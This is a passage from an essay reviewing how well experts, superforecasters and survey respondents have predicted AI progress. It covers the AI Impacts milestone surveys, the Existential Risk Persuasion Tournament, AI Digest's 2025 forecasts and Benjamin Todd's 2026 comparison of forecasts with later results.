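Tetlock's next project shows that some people can do much better over short periods. His team won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%, so nobody could earn a good score from easy ones. Most questions were about events less than a year away.

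Open Philanthropy published some of the project's results by how far ahead the forecasts were made. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at predicting whether the event would happen. The superforecasters did well above chance, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser suggests that their accuracy might decline fairly slowly over longer periods too, but forecasts of human-level AI can extend 25 times as far ahead as these did.

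### When experience makes experts accurate

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The field must have regular patterns, and the expert must be able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Bridge players meet both, since they play thousands of hands and soon learn whether each bid was a mistake. Tetlock's experts mostly met neither, because political events rarely repeat closely and commentators can go for years without anyone checking their predictions.

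Forecasts of the brain's computing power and of AI dates meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Cost of wind power | Brain's computing power | Date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Many technologies with recorded costs | None for a whole brain, a few for parts such as the retina | None |
| Wait for feedback | About a year | Unknown for the whole brain, often months or years for one type of cell | Often decades |
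| Stability | Trends hold until policies or markets change | The brain stays the same | Investment, methods and regulation keep changing |

The brain's computing power is a more stable subject for expert estimates than dates are. A measurement of firing rates from 2005 is still useful, and each new experiment adds to it. Neuroscientists also get feedback on smaller questions, such as when a model fails to predict how a cell responds, but none on the brain as a whole.

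AI researchers quickly learn whether their own programs work, which probably makes them good at predicting the next experiment, but this gives them no practice at predicting an event decades away. In *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, Grawitch argues that experts are more useful for deciding which evidence to collect than for giving answers on demand. For AI, that could mean asking researchers what today's systems can't do and what evidence would show that this had changed.

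### What carries over to AI

Overconfidence is the finding most likely to apply to AI experts. Studies found it among wind experts, futurists and political commentators, and AI researchers get no better feedback on their long-range forecasts than those groups did. Forecasters should therefore widen the ranges that AI experts give, although none of these studies shows by how much.

Energy experts expected too little progress, but that only partly supports the conclusion that AI will arrive sooner than AI experts think. The energy studies measured how fast existing technologies became cheaper, so they are better evidence about the parts of an AI forecast that have trends of their own, such as the price of computation or the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, for example, was too low in much the same way as the wind forecasts. For the date of a new invention,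 Kahn and Wiener's list and the study by Fye and colleagues are closer comparisons. Kahn and Wiener expected too much, and the forecasts in the study missed about equally in both directions. The study also found that experts were worse at predicting when something would happen than whether it would, and AI surveys mostly ask about timing.

Forecasters of wind power costs can compare their forecasts with new figures each year, and can use the errors in past extrapolations to decide how wide the next range should be. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive don't allow this yearly check, because it will arrive only once, if at all. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 will get a Brier score of 0.81 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't, but neither score will show whether 10% was reasonable on the evidence they had.

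People may disagree about when to score the forecast, since "every task" is open to interpretation, as "high-IQ machines" was in 1964. Organisers can get more feedback by asking experts about AI results that are a year or two away, although skill at predicting those may not carry over to human-level AI.

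## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Predictions like this gave AI forecasters a reputation for always saying "in 20 years". Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested that reputation in the 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

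Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that their dataset didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that showed whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which describes how someone arrived at a date. Sotala agreed that this had probably happened. We therefore can't tell from the study whether experts predict differently from other people.

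The claim about 20 years is also doubtful. Most of the 95 predictions gave a different number of years, and people who think AI is centuries away rarely publish a date for it. Polls ask everyone in a group, and in both Michie's 1972 poll and the 2006 vote at Dartmouth, fewer than one person in five chose 20 years or less. The AI Impacts surveys also don't fit Platt's Law, a similar joke described by Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*, which holds that AI is always 30 years away. They put even odds of HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Simon's 20-year forecast was wrong, but a forecast isn't wrong just because it gives a date 20 years away.

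### Scoring the AI Impacts milestones

Nobody can score the predicted dates for HLMI yet, but AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, 32 in each of its 2016 and 2022 surveys and 39 in 2023. Some of the predicted dates for these tasks have passed, and AI has done some of the other tasks before the predicted date.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | When AI did it |
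|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | By 2033 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | By 2033 | 2022 (disputed) |
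| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not by early 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 (in part) |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

The dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are medians of individual answers. The 2023 dates come from averaged curves, which reached 50% within ten years for all but six tasks. The two methods can give quite different dates, so the apparent move from 2037 to 2045 for theorems doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic. When Grace and colleagues compared similar answers from 2022 and 2023, they found almost no change on that task.

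Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts after six and a half years. He judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times as close, so the researchers had a good sense of the overall pace.

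The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Someone who knew that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have given every task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The researchers did have some sense of which tasks were more likely, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. He also rounded their probabilities down, which made their forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

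The 2022 panel did much worse. Writing in 2023, Alexander found that nine tasks had happened before the panel's median date and none after it. That count is unfair because the panel's earliest median date was 2024, so nothing could have been late yet. The more serious problem is that the panel had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT could do five of them when it came out three months after the survey, and the panel's median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

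The panel also gave future dates for things AI had already done. The AI Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but AI Impacts kept the poker question so that the surveys would match. The median answer was 2027. Some of the researchers may have assumed that AI hadn't yet done any task on the list, and that they had misunderstood a task if it seemed already done. This doesn't explain their answers about the ChatGPT tasks, which AI hadn't yet done at the time of the survey.

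Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a fairly hard task, regardless of when they are asked. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas if they had kept to their original dates, none would have moved. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between the two. The 2016 panel may therefore have been partly lucky, because AI mastered many of the moderately hard tasks in about the five to ten years that people would have guessed out of habit.

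### When a task counts as done

These scores depend on someone's judgement of what AI has achieved. AI Impacts asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore counted only public achievements, so he may have missed tasks that a lab could have done but didn't attempt. If so, the researchers' forecast dates were later, relative to actual progress, than his scores suggest.

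One task in the 2016 survey was to explain game moves in a way that would feel "concise and complete to a layman". A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* thought AI could do this, partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves in a chess game, though it then began making impossible moves. Levermore and Alexander both counted the task as done, but someone who wanted the explanations to be true as well as plausible could reasonably disagree.

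Levermore and Alexander both marked the StarCraft II task as not done. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional players by early 2019, but it read the game's data directly, and the survey required a program that played from a video of the screen. Levermore and Alexander disagreed about the history essay, which only Alexander counted as done. Alexander also wasn't entirely consistent, since he listed AI as having transcribed speech and rebuilt a scene from video in his table for 2016 but not in his table for 2022.

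The theorem task has the same problem. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, but the task in the survey also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, and to do so routinely. So I've marked that row "in part".

### The tournament's AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both short-range questions and questions about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers, four of which were about AI. Three of the four asked for the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability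 each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four failed forecasts depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so someone who misjudged that would have got all of them wrong.

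The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was small and not statistically significant. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slow. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Part of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore have come from a general tendency to expect progress, which helps in a field that is moving fast.

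Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This result covers all subjects, including many unlikely events that didn't happen, but assuming no change would have predicted the AI benchmarks very poorly.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

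| Measure | Figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
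| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath came from two errors that cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high.

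Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, for an average of 81%. This is much better calibration than the wind experts showed, although only about 130 to 150 people gave a usable range for each benchmark. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

The survey also included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved, because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system. Epoch AI later resolved it as "yes", because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. The median forecast looks too low only if you accept that decision.

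### Forecasts for 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

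| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | LEAP experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33% soon after the LEAP survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
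| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd is a useful judge because he reports his own misses, but there are reasons for some caution about his ranking of the groups. LEAP panellists all answer the same questions, while company leaders choose what to predict in public and often word their predictions vaguely. Company leaders also have an interest in sounding optimistic, which happened to make them more accurate in a period of fast progress.

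The experts' programming forecasts were too low, but the small number of test problems makes the gap look more dramatic than it was. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. According to a comment on the report, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the experts' 14% means about two. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025.

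The forecast for METR's time horizon went out of date while the survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, and the model's time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes nearly matched the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. In late October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track.

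The experts' forecast implied a sharp slowdown. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using that April, the time horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks implied a further slowdown, because even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in 2027.

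The largest error was in forecasts about mathematics. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, now published, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was more hopeful, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but that question also counted AI that substantially helped a human solve the problem.

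Some detailed scenarios have done well. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* grades a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, the grader judged 19 completely correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. People are more likely to grade a scenario that seems to be coming true, so these results are better evidence of Kokotajlo's accuracy than of forecasters' accuracy in general.

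### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd blames his early errors mainly on the trend he chose. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. If progress had slowed again, his forecasts would have been too fast. A single run of bad luck could have made most people's forecasts wrong in the same direction.

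He also thinks he misunderstood how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the same number of points each year will underestimate how fast scores rise. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both problems, and he says his forecasts improved.

Out-of-date information explains some of the errors in the AI Digest survey. It listed the best Cybench score as 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Its revenue figure included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting point was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that starting point. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, so most of the error in their revenue forecasts came from underestimating growth.

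Many respondents also wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which might draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. A respondent could have been right about the technology and still given a low forecast for this reason.

Forecasters' consistent underestimates of AI progress come mostly from the period since 2022, which suggests that they were surprised by a change in pace more than that they always expect too little. A 2021 review of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Coefficient Giving (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found that the site's forecasts on AI clearly beat naive baselines.

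### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts about robots have most consistently been too early. The 2016 panel expected AI to be able to fold laundry by about 2021, but in early 2023 it still couldn't meet the survey's standard. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports even odds that machines could replace truck drivers within ten years. This forecast is hard to score because the question, like the others, was about feasibility. But researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 panel for replacing truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for replacing AI researchers.

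AI Digest's respondents overestimated how concerned the public would be about AI. Some thought job losses would make AI a major political issue in 2025, which didn't happen. The respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by seven points.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Companies can evidently spend a great deal on AI before it shows up in national statistics.

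### From next year's benchmarks to dates decades away

A mistake about a growth rate gets worse with time. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months and a forecaster expects it to double every seven, the forecast will be about half the true value after eight months, but after five years the true value will be nearly 90 times the forecast. A mistake about a single jump doesn't grow this way. If a new method brings every later result forward by a year, a forecast for 2050 should move by one year. The errors since 2022 probably include both kinds, and a year or two of results isn't enough to tell them apart.

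HLMI also requires AI to do every task, so the slowest task sets the date. In the 2023 survey, the latest forecast among the 39 tasks was 2050, for solving a famous mathematical problem. The forecast for installing the wiring in a new house was 2040. AI solved the mathematical problem 24 years early, but if the forecast for wiring is right, AI still won't be able to do all 39 tasks until 2040. The errors in the forecasts for mathematics and programming matter more for LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work.

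Researchers don't seem to work out their long-range dates from their shorter-range ones. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the dates for individual tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 13 years and the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) by 48. We therefore can't use a correction of a few years to the short-range dates to work out how far to move the long-range ones.

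Accuracy over one year also doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

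Forecasts over five to eight years would be a better test. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, and one of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.
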